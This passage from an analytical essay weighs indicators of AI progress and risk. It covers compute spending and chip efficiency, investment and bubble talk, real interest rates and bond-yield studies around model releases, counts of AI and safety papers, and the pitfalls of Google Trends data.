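| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 |

(Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales, so it need not match any pair of years.)

The amount of computing power sold grew by a similar factor in 2024 and 2025. Higher spending accounted for nearly all of the growth in 2024, while better chips, mainly Nvidia's Blackwell generation, accounted for more than half in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at spending would have seen growth slow sharply in 2025, even though compute growth barely slowed. That year's jump in performance per dollar was unusual. The average gain since 2023 is 49% a year, and if chips return to that pace, spending must grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year for compute to keep growing 2.5-fold.

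It is uncertain how long buyers can sustain that. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks a faster build-up would require "dramatic economic changes".

Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world total for a while if they use a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Most of the world's AI compute probably still goes to other uses. If the leading developers used 25% of it (an invented figure), and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise to 40% after one year and 64% after two. After three years they would need slightly more than all of it, so their growth would have to slow to that of the total well before then.

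The link between compute and capability is looser. Better methods can raise capability quickly while compute follows its usual trend, as they probably did at Anthropic. Chips also differ in which tasks they suit. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Growth in the capacity to run agents is more relevant to some risks, such as large numbers of agents carrying out cyberattacks.

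Spending is still one of the better inputs to a forecast because it gives earlier notice than any benchmark score. Companies order chips and start building data centers months or years before models run in them, so capital spending in 2026 is evidence about how much compute developers will have in 2027 and 2028.

### What investors are betting on

The argument from investors' judgement is weaker. Investors ask whether a project will make money for its owners, which is a different question from whether it will transform the world or be dangerous.

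Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators have historically captured only about 3% of the total benefit of new technologies to society. So AI could change daily life enormously and still disappoint investors, if competition keeps prices low. It could also make a few companies very rich without changing much else. The harms of AI also fall mostly on people outside the companies that develop it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer's share price may hardly move.

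Investment can also make sense when success is unlikely. Suppose a project costs $1 and has a 10% chance of paying $15, and otherwise pays nothing. It returns $1.50 on average, so a sensible investor with many such projects will fund it even though she thinks it will probably fail. Someone who saw only her investment could easily conclude that she expects the project to succeed. Companies that already sell software or advertising also invest because they fear losing their existing business to a rival with better AI.

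If everyone died, an investor's shares would be worthless to her, and so would the money from selling them. She therefore has little reason to let the possibility of extinction affect her choice of shares, however likely she thinks it is. This means heavy investment in AI is not evidence that investors have considered the risk of extinction and found it small.

### The boom of the 1980s

Investors, governments and researchers have been enthusiastic about AI before. In the early 1980s the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists. One of the first successes was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to choose components for customers' orders. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that by 1986 it was saving the company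 an estimated $40 million a year. They also write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Hundreds of companies sold expert systems, robots, or computers built specially to run AI programs.

Governments also invested in AI. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason and converse like people. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own, partly because they feared falling behind. Attendance at the main American AI conference grew from roughly a thousand at its first meeting in 1980 to about five thousand by the middle of the decade.

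Expert systems were expensive to maintain, because somebody had to revise the rules whenever the business changed, and they failed in odd ways on cases the rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary machines had become cheaper and just as fast. Many of the companies went out of business, and within a few years conference attendance had dropped by more than half. When the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times that Japan had spent more than $400 million on it and was offering to give the software away.

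A person in 1985 who deferred to investors would have wrongly expected a transformation within about a decade. Comparing investment with government spending and conference attendance would not have helped, because all three reflected the same enthusiasm. Japan's plan frightened other governments into spending, public money attracted companies, and the companies sent their staff to the conferences.

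The indicator has also failed in the other direction. Total corporate investment in the AI Index fell 44%, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. Fewer or smaller acquisitions accounted for more than half of the drop. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during this period, so anyone who used total investment to judge how much AI would matter would have become less interested just as these systems came out.

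The 1980s provide much weaker evidence against using spending as an input. Most of the money then paid people to write rules, and writing more rules did not produce general ability. Today much of the money buys compute, which researchers have found to improve models fairly predictably over many years. That relationship could stop holding, but forecasters can track it directly instead of relying on investors' claims.

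### Is the present boom a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay more for assets than later profits justify, and prices eventually crash. People who think AI is in a bubble point first to the gap between spending and revenue.

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It was therefore spending about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Its annualised revenue (the latest rate of sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). That figure had hardly changed in two months, although OpenAI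 describes itself as "rapidly growing".

Even OpenAI's revenue depends on what is counted. In September 2026, many outlets reported an annualized figure of $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) cites sources who said this figure had been adjusted upward to include the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them.

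If everything the four big technology companies buy in 2026 lasts five years, they will have to earn back roughly $146 billion a year on $730 billion of spending before they make a profit. The five-year lifespan is a guess, since buildings last longer and chips may not last that long. This estimate covers only one year's purchases, and the companies also spent heavily in 2025 and plan to continue.

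Investors have become nervous. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost $500 billion in market value after its October results showed slower growth in advertising. Businesses such as advertising pay for much of the AI spending. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Past that point they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. A company can absorb a mistake it paid for out of profits, but it may have to cut back suddenly if it borrowed the money.

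There is also evidence of real demand. InternetUA reports 48% growth for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which reached $33.2 billion in a quarter. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that data-centre construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. The effect is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history because most of the money is spent on imports. Both estimates measure the effect of building and owning AI, which would look the same whether or not the AI turned out to be useful. Only productivity gains would be evidence of usefulness, and Furman calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large".

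A crash in AI investment would affect how quickly AI advances, but it would not settle whether AI is dangerous. If spending on chips stopped growing and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, new compute would double about every 20 months instead of every nine. If spending fell by half in a single year, the chips sold that year would still have about three-quarters of the computing power of those sold the year before, and they would add to what was already installed. Developers would have less money for experiments and some would close, but existing models and any risks they pose would remain.

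### The argument from interest rates

Share prices reflect profits, but real long-term interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, might show more directly what investors expect for the world as a whole. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these rates should rise if investors expect either very fast growth or human extinction.

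Their reasoning starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years gains little by putting money aside, and may prefer to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead gains nothing. In either case fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest version,

r = ρ + θg

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience (how much they prefer having things now), and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. The last number, *θ*, determines how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *θ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who has twice as much to spend. A yearly probability of extinction, *h*, works like additional impatience:

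r = ρ + h + θg

With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, the formula gives these rates:

| What investors expect | r |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1% a year | 1% + 0 + 1% = 2% |
| The same, with a 2.2% yearly chance of extinction | 1% + 2.2% + 1% = 4.2% |
| Growth of 30% a year | 1% + 0 + 30% = 31% |

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as growth of 30%. A real interest rate of 31% would be unprecedented, and nobody could overlook it.

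But investors who are unsure would produce a much weaker signal. Suppose they see a 20% chance of ten years of 30% growth and an 80% chance of ordinary growth. The ten-year interest rate would be much lower than the weighted average of the rates in the two cases, about 7.8%, because investors average the present value of a future dollar, not the rates. A dollar in ten years is worth 82 cents today in the ordinary case and 4.5 cents in the fast-growth case. The weighted average is 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 4.5, or about 66 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 4.1%.

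A 2.2% yearly chance of extinction, or about 20% over ten years, gives a real interest rate of 4.2%. If the rate rose from 2% to a little over 4%, an observer could not tell whether investors expected enormous wealth or feared human extinction, or even whether AI was the cause. Real rates can also rise for other reasons. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about three percentage points between late 2021 and late 2023, when the central bank was fighting inflation.

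Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low either because transformative AI was unlikely in that period or because investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Others have used market prices more confidently. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites interest rates and asset prices as evidence that investors think such AI improbable.

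Some empirical evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Real interest rates were higher where people expected more growth, and high real rates tended to come before faster growth. But this evidence comes from ordinary economies, where a difference of two or three percentage points in growth is large, and nobody has data on what happens to bonds when investors expect growth of 30%.

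Expected growth from AI might also fail to raise interest rates for several reasons. If AI makes the future more uncertain, cautious people save more, which pushes rates down. With *θ* at 2, uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way around expected growth lowers the rate by 2 points, enough to cancel the effect of one extra point of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves cite work by the economist Philip Trammell on one form of this problem. If growth brings new products that people badly want, extra money stays valuable however rich they get, so they have no reason to save less.

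AI's effect on interest rates may depend most on how wealth is distributed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports on a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, and the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to have less. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presented a model in which rates rise before any breakthrough. If reasonable assumptions can produce both results, the level of interest rates alone is weak evidence about AI.

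### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in bond yields, which avoids the problem with using their levels. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. If investors think AI will transform the economy, yields should move when a major new model is released, because the release is news. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important model.

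Yields on some US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around an AI model release and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside experts often get early access.

Many other things happened in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With a window of 30 days, the figure was about 13%, which is too high to rule out luck. They also ran a different test that kept the release dates but shifted the bond data forwards and backwards in time, and the figures were 8% and 15%.

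They then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly after the 17 releases that moved it earlier, and the probability of such a result by chance was under 1% in the shorter window. Yields did not change significantly after the other 13. The fall was therefore concentrated among releases where AI progress seemed to be speeding up. This pattern would be unlikely if the release dates had merely coincided with other financial news.

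It is also the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' formula predicts for good news about AI. A simple model with *θ* set to 2 implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by *θ*. Neither is an obvious reaction to news that AI is improving faster than people thought.

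Andrews and Farboodi can at least reject the idea that changing fears of extinction explain all of the movement in bond prices. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature in the same year are both worthless if nobody is left to be paid. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore move both prices by the same proportion. But at long maturities, the prices of ordinary bonds rose relative to those of inflation-linked bonds, so investors must also have changed their minds about futures in which people survive.

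Maresca's model could account for falling yields, since faster AI progress would shift wealth towards shareholders. Another possibility is that AI makes the US government more likely to collect enough tax to pay its debts, which makes its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields mean lower hopes for growth. But safer government debt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because yields on highly rated company bonds fell too and the price of insurance against a US default mostly showed no unusual change.

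Whether a model is open or closed may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on an early version of the study and separates models that anyone can download from those that companies keep private. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. If investors cared only about how capable AI was becoming, yields should have moved in the same direction around both.

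The whole result warrants caution. It rests on only 30 events, 16 of them in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, which sent investors looking for safe bonds. Leaving out any one date changes little, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant. Nvidia's share price also mostly behaved as it did around random dates, which is odd because news big enough to change people's expectations for the whole economy ought to affect the company that sells the chips.

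Andrews and Farboodi's conclusion that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously is modest and reasonable, but it does not show whether those investors expect the transformation to go well. Bond traders are also poorly placed to correct a price that ignores extinction. A trader who is sure that humanity has ten years left can borrow money and spend it, but she would not be alive to collect a payoff once her prediction came true, and rivals who are wrong lose nothing until then.

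## Counts of research papers

People use counts of research papers to measure how much AI research is produced. For the latest AI Index, Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications from 2024, 6.3% more than in 2023 and about two and a half times the 102,000 from 2013. They made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex, the free database used for the count. The figures came out in April 2026 but stop at 2024, because databases take a long time to add new publications.

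### What counts as an AI paper

A program called the CSO Classifier identifies which papers are about AI. It compares each paper's title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer science topics, first for exact matches and then for words with related meanings. It then drops topics that don't fit the rest and adds the broader areas that the remaining ones belong to. A paper on one kind of neural network can therefore be counted even if its abstract never mentions AI.

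A paper can have several topic labels, so the breakdown by topic is easy to misread. Stanford HAI reports that machine learning made up 37% of AI research in 2024, but that is its share of the roughly 529,000 labels across the ten main topics. About 196,000 of the 258,000 papers, or 76%, have the machine learning label.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, tracks research with its own classifiers, and its figures imply many more AI articles than the AI Index found. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. That makes about 2.25 million AI articles in six years. The AI Index found about 243,000 in 2023, so if output rose every year, its total for those six years is below 1.5 million. Even if the share is as high as 2.5%, ETO's total is 1.8 million.

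Stanford HAI counts only computer science, whereas ETO searches hundreds of millions of articles and probably finds many AI papers in medicine, physics and other fields. Both sources count work in English, so language doesn't explain the gap. Papers outside computer science also affect the growth rate. According to a summary of the AI Index by the United Nations University (UNU), AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew 26% in 2025, about four times as fast as the AI Index's main count had grown the year before.

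### arXiv in autumn 2026

Older estimates of growth often come from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of papers posted each month in four of arXiv's AI categories doubled about every 23 months. The AI Index's count rose two and a half times from 2013 to 2024, but at that pace it would have risen more than fiftyfold. One likely reason is that AI researchers were moving to arXiv in those years, so the archive grew much faster than the research did.

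By 2026 arXiv as a whole was growing almost that fast. In September it received 40,363 submissions in all fields, according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions to its "cs.AI" category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to an arXiv chart relayed by 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

| Series | Period | Change | Doubling time |
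|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in the AI Index | 2013 to 2024 | 102,000 to 258,000 | about 8 years |
| All arXiv submissions in September | 2016 to 2024 | 9,869 to 20,569 | about 7.5 years |
| All arXiv submissions in September | 2024 to 2026 | 20,569 to 40,363 | about 2 years |
| arXiv submissions in cs.AI | 2024 to 2026 | more than sixfold | about 9 months or less |

The arXiv rows count all submissions, including those that volunteer moderators later reject. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, including rejected ones. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI.

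October still set a record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Doubling every two years requires growth of about 3% a month, so the author cap may have slowed growth a little, but one month of data is too little to tell.

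The small effect is not surprising. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Most researchers also never write more than two papers a month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) of the news site 404 Media that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers. Unless those authors have found a way around the limit, much of October's total must come from people it doesn't affect.

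### Papers and ideas

A count of papers used to be a rough measure of research because every paper took a lot of work. Suppose a researcher needs two months to work out an idea and one month to write it up, so she produces four papers a year. If AI reduces the writing to a day or so, she has time for nearly six ideas. If she also splits each idea into two papers, she publishes almost twelve, which is nearly three times as many papers from less than 50% more ideas.

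The splitting is common enough to have a name, "salami papers". Gault quotes arXiv as saying it also sees more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more dense papers written by AI. In late 2025 arXiv stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv as saying that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". In 2026 arXiv also began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. These rules change who can submit what, so totals from before and after them are not quite comparable.

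The surge in papers written by language models is evidence of their capability. A few years ago, language models could not write a technical paper that a specialist had to read carefully before rejecting it. Now they write so many that specialists can't keep up. But this is a low standard, since a paper can take a moderator hours to assess without containing a correct new result.

Some of the extra papers are also real science. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, argues that a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that arXiv has made the pace of published science depend on its volunteers' spare time. If she is right about most of the new papers, the count still tracks research, which is now happening faster. But the totals don't distinguish these papers from those by the authors Dietterich complains about. So the doubling since 2024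 is good evidence that AI can write papers, but it doesn't reliably show how much more people have discovered.

### What else distorts the count

Much of the most important research never reaches a database. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry made over 90% of notable AI models in 2025 and that "frontier labs are disclosing less". Companies produced only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, and the number of their papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 for 2022 to 6 for 2024. That fall probably overstates the decline in their contribution. Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must leave out papers that companies published jointly with universities. Still, companies have reason to keep secret the methods that give their models an advantage, and a count of papers misses any methods they don't publish.

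Changes in vocabulary can raise the count. If a statistician starts calling her methods "machine learning", her papers may be counted as AI research even though her work hasn't changed, and she has a reason to use the term when AI attracts money and students. Krenn and colleagues met a similar problem when they mapped the concepts in 143,000 AI papers. Research seemed to be concentrating on fewer concepts over time. They thought the field might really have narrowed to a few methods such as deep learning, or researchers might just be using more consistent terms. It is hard to distinguish changes in research from changes in vocabulary with a program that reads only titles and abstracts, so the 26% growth in the natural sciences may also partly reflect vocabulary.

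Universities and funders reward researchers for publishing a lot, so Goodhart's law affected paper counts long before AI could write. AI has made it much easier to respond to that incentive.

### Citations, conferences and researchers

Counting citations gives more weight to papers that other researchers use, and it can reverse a ranking by volume. Organisations in China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and those in the United States 7.3%, but American authors contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited papers and Chinese authors to 41. The volume figures are uncertain because the database had no country for 39% of the papers. Citations also take years to build up, so they are a poor guide to a field that changes in months. AI-written papers add to citation counts too.

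Experts review conference papers, so counts of accepted papers should be harder to inflate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. Its figures imply roughly 3,000 acceptances in 2019 and 12,000 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The conferences kept accepting between 20% and 30% of submissions, so those 12,000 papers imply 40,000 to 60,000 submissions to two conferences. The steady acceptance rate also makes review a weaker filter, because if reviewers accept about a quarter of whatever arrives, an increase in weak submissions raises the number of accepted papers too.

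A count of researchers is the measure least sensitive to AI writing. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, a much slower pace than arXiv's recent doubling. Conference attendance is a looser substitute, because it also includes people who come out of enthusiasm, as many did in the 1980s. But head counts will understate growth in research, which paper counts can overstate, as AI agents let the same number of researchers do more work.

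Testing models is a better way to judge their capability than any of these counts, which are more useful for seeing where researchers put their effort.

### The share of research on safety

Of the paper counts, the share of AI research that concerns safety bears most directly on risk, because safeguards depend partly on that research. The most recent estimate comes from the same study of the three conferences, which used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort every paper by title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety's share rose from 0.3% (about 9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, and averaged 4.2% over the period.

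ETO's 2% covers earlier years and a far wider range of journals and conferences than the conference study. ETO also defines safety much more broadly, to include "everything in the ballpark". There is no agreed definition. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype*, some safety researchers object to including topics such as bias, while others welcome it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two largely parallel tracks, one on deceptive systems and existential risk and the other on present harms and social bias. The conference study puts the second track in a separate class, so a looser definition can't explain its higher figure for 2026. The higher figure more likely reflects recent growth and the choice of leading conferences.

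Small shares are also hard to measure. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 AI papers are about safety. A classifier that finds all 200 but mislabels 1% of the others will count 298, so the measured share will be about 3% instead of 2%, and about a third of the papers counted will be mistakes. ETO warns that its model produces some false positives.

ETO reported 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. Its *AI safety* page now lists 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024, although the total should have risen because American output grew by 66% over those years. ETO has presumably revised its data or its classifier, so a difference of a percentage point between two such estimates means very little.

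In the conference study, 48% of the safety papers are about interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) or alignment training (teaching it to behave as intended), both of which can also help a company build a better product. Only 34 papers in eight years concern scheming and deception, and 9 concern control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. However, a count of conference papers leaves out work published elsewhere, such as METR's study of Anthropic and Kaplan's note on pretraining loss, which came out on the organisations' own websites.

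People who think AI risk is neglected often cite the small share of AI papers that are about safety. Their view has some support, since most published AI research has some other aim and an extra safety researcher joins a fairly small field. But the growth in safety papers is evidence against the idea that the field ignores the subject, and most of that growth comes from outside the specialist organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list, compared with 150 of the 954 safety papers the study could check in 2026.

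The share of AI papers that are about safety can't show whether the effort is enough, because that depends on how hard the problem is. If existing methods nearly work, 2% of a huge field may be plenty, but even 50% may not be enough if nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than people. The share can also fall without any drop in safety work. If 2,000 of 100,000 papers are about safety and researchers using AI to write double the number of other papers, the share falls from 2% to about 1%.

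Company secrecy may have the opposite effect, making safety a larger share of what a company publishes than of the research it does. One commenter discussing *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, a January 2026 attempt to compare companies by their publications, wrote that leading laboratories rarely publish research that improves their best models, though many still publish useful safety work. How a company divides its computing power would be better evidence, but METR's attempt to check this at Anthropic ended before it reached a conclusion.

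## Search interest and public concern

People who write about AI risk often present a chart of rising searches for "AI safety" as a sign that the public has begun to worry. These charts usually come from Google Trends, a free tool with data back to 2004. The OECD's AI policy site also uses Google Trends, and the site's method note, *Google Trends Data*, treats the figures as a measure of public interest in a topic.

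### How Google makes the index

Google takes a sample of searches, works out what share of them match a term in a given place and period, and rescales the shares so that the highest is 100. Here is an invented example:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All searches in the sample | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Searches for the term | 20 | 60 |
| Searches for the term per million | 20 | 30 |
| Index | 67 | 100 |

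If searches for a term triple from week 1 to week 2 while total searches double, the term's share of searches grows only by half, for example from 20 to 30 per million. If the share then jumps to 120 per million in week 3, that week becomes the chart's new peak and is set to 100, and the first two weeks drop to 17 and 25. An earlier surge of interest can therefore look tiny on a chart because a bigger one came later.

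The index also does not show how many people searched. "AI risk" and "weather" each peak at 100 when charted separately, so Google recommends comparing a term with something familiar, such as a food or a celebrity. Google adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy and shows a zero when too few people searched for a term.

Google Trends draws a new sample daily, so its results can vary with the day someone downloads them. Moon and Barlev (2026), who wrote a guide to the tool for psychologists, measured this variation by downloading the same series on six days. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, series without zeros averaged 0.95, but those with more than 50% zeros averaged 0.06, which makes them too inconsistent to be useful.

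Google Trends can measure searches for a term or a topic. According to Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, a term matches every search that contains its words, in any order, but not plurals, synonyms or misspellings. "AI risk" therefore includes searches for an AI risk management course but not searches for "AI dangers". A topic groups searches about the same concept in any language, but Google doesn't publish the list of searches in each topic. Moon and Barlev found that the weather topic seemed to omit the Spanish words for weather, and that interest in the animal topic "Lion" jumped when Apple released an operating system called Lion. The OECD had to remove Adobe Illustrator from its AI results because people also abbreviate it to "AI".

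Search interest is also hard to compare across years. Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues (2025) note in *Setting trends with google* that Google changed its data collection at the start of 2016, 2017 and 2022 without clearly documenting the changes. A chart of interest in AI that begins before 2022 therefore mixes data collected in different ways. Chatbots may distort the data for more recent years, because a question to ChatGPT about whether AI is dangerous does not appear in Google's data. Heavy users of AI are probably the most likely to ask a chatbot instead of searching.

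### The unexplained rise of summer 2025

On 5 June 2025, Google's index for the terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply. It stayed high until 2 August, when it fell back to its earlier path of steady growth.

One suggested cause is a European Commission consultation on the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which might have led people asked for comments to look up the subject. But it opened on 6 June, a day after the rise, and closed six weeks later, about two weeks before the fall. The fall does coincide with the day the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Staff preparing for that deadline might have searched less afterwards, but it is unlikely that they all did so from one day to the next.

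American politics is another possible explanation. Mulcrone's *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?* describes a study by the news site Cybernews and the AI company nexos.ai, which found that searches about AI regulation and privacy rose 256% between the weeks of 25 May and 22 June. The researchers attributed the rise to events such as a new Texas law on AI and an appeal by 260 lawmakers against a proposed ban on state AI rules. However, interest in news usually fades gradually, whereas this rise ended overnight.

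A technical cause would explain the sudden start and end more easily. Google says it sometimes leaves automated searches in the data so that the people behind them don't learn they have been detected. Google's processing can also go wrong. In November 2023, Moon and Barlev found that worldwide search interest in nearly every term they checked had jumped or collapsed for a single day, 30 October. The anomaly was gone when they downloaded the data again later. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes a similar fault one mid-October, when unrelated search terms rose at the same time and in the same pattern.

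Each explanation predicts something that a person with access to the data could check:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| The EU consultation | A rise mainly in Europe, mostly on working days, along with searches for the AI Act |
| American regulation news | A rise mainly in the United States that follows the amount of news coverage |
| Automated searches | A rise in these exact phrases but not in similar ones, with little difference between weekdays and weekends |
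| A fault in Google's data | The same rise in unrelated terms, which might disappear in a later download |

Nobody appears to have established the cause. The curve's sharp edges make a technical cause more likely, but that is a guess. If it is right, part of the 256% rise that the Cybernews study attributed to politics may have been the same artefact, since the dates overlap. Anyone who used the chart in July 2025 to show growing public alarm would have been relying on eight weeks of unexplained data.

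### Reading fear into a search phrase

The Cybernews study covered American searches from January to October 2025. Its researchers chose phrases they thought expressed worry and sorted them into five groups. Searches about control and regulation ranked near the top, and those about jobs ranked lowest. Journalists concluded that Americans were more worried about losing control of AI than about losing their jobs to it.

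This conclusion depends on what people meant by the phrases. The control group included "is AI legal", but a student who wants to use a chatbot for an essay or a designer worried about copyright might type that without fearing that AI will escape human control. Someone afraid of losing her job may search for vacancies or retraining courses without mentioning AI. The ranking also depends on how many common phrases the researchers put in each group.

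A different search phrase gives a different result. menews247's *Do you know that the United States is the most AI-anxious country* reports that the email company ZeroBounce counted 440,000 searches for "AI job loss" in the United States and ranked Americans as the most anxious people in the world about AI replacing jobs. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because ZeroBounce compared countries rather than worries. But the other study's headline suggests that Americans worry relatively little about their jobs, so people who read only the headlines would get opposite impressions.

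Percentage changes in search interest can also be confusing. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that job-related searches in the Cybernews study rose 233% in one week of October, after news of layoffs at Amazon. Other coverage of the same study reported no notable increase. Both descriptions could be fair, because a rise from 3 to 10 on a 100-point index, for example, is a 233% increase but still leaves the index low.

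### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of search data is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Google's engineers had picked 45 searches that had risen and fallen in line with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC needed a week or two to collect reports from doctors, while Google had its search data immediately, so hospitals could in principle get an earlier warning.

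The estimates were good at first, but they missed the early wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. After Google revised the model, they ran too high. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point it predicted more than twice as many doctor visits as the CDC recorded. Even CDC data that were several weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

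Lazer and colleagues blamed two things. Google had searched 50 million terms for ones that fitted just 1,152 data points, so some matched by luck, including terms that simply peaked in winter, as flu does. Google had also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which altered what people typed. Moon and Barlev emphasise a third cause, that healthy people looked up flu symptoms because the news had worried them, so a search did not necessarily mean that someone was sick.

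That last problem is worse for AI, because nearly everyone who searches for "AI risk" has heard about it from somebody else, and very few have experienced anything comparable to a fever themselves. The CDC's patient counts exposed Flu Trends' errors. No agency has a comparable count for the danger from AI, so a search index could overstate that danger by a factor of two for years without anyone being able to show it.

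### When searches do track opinion

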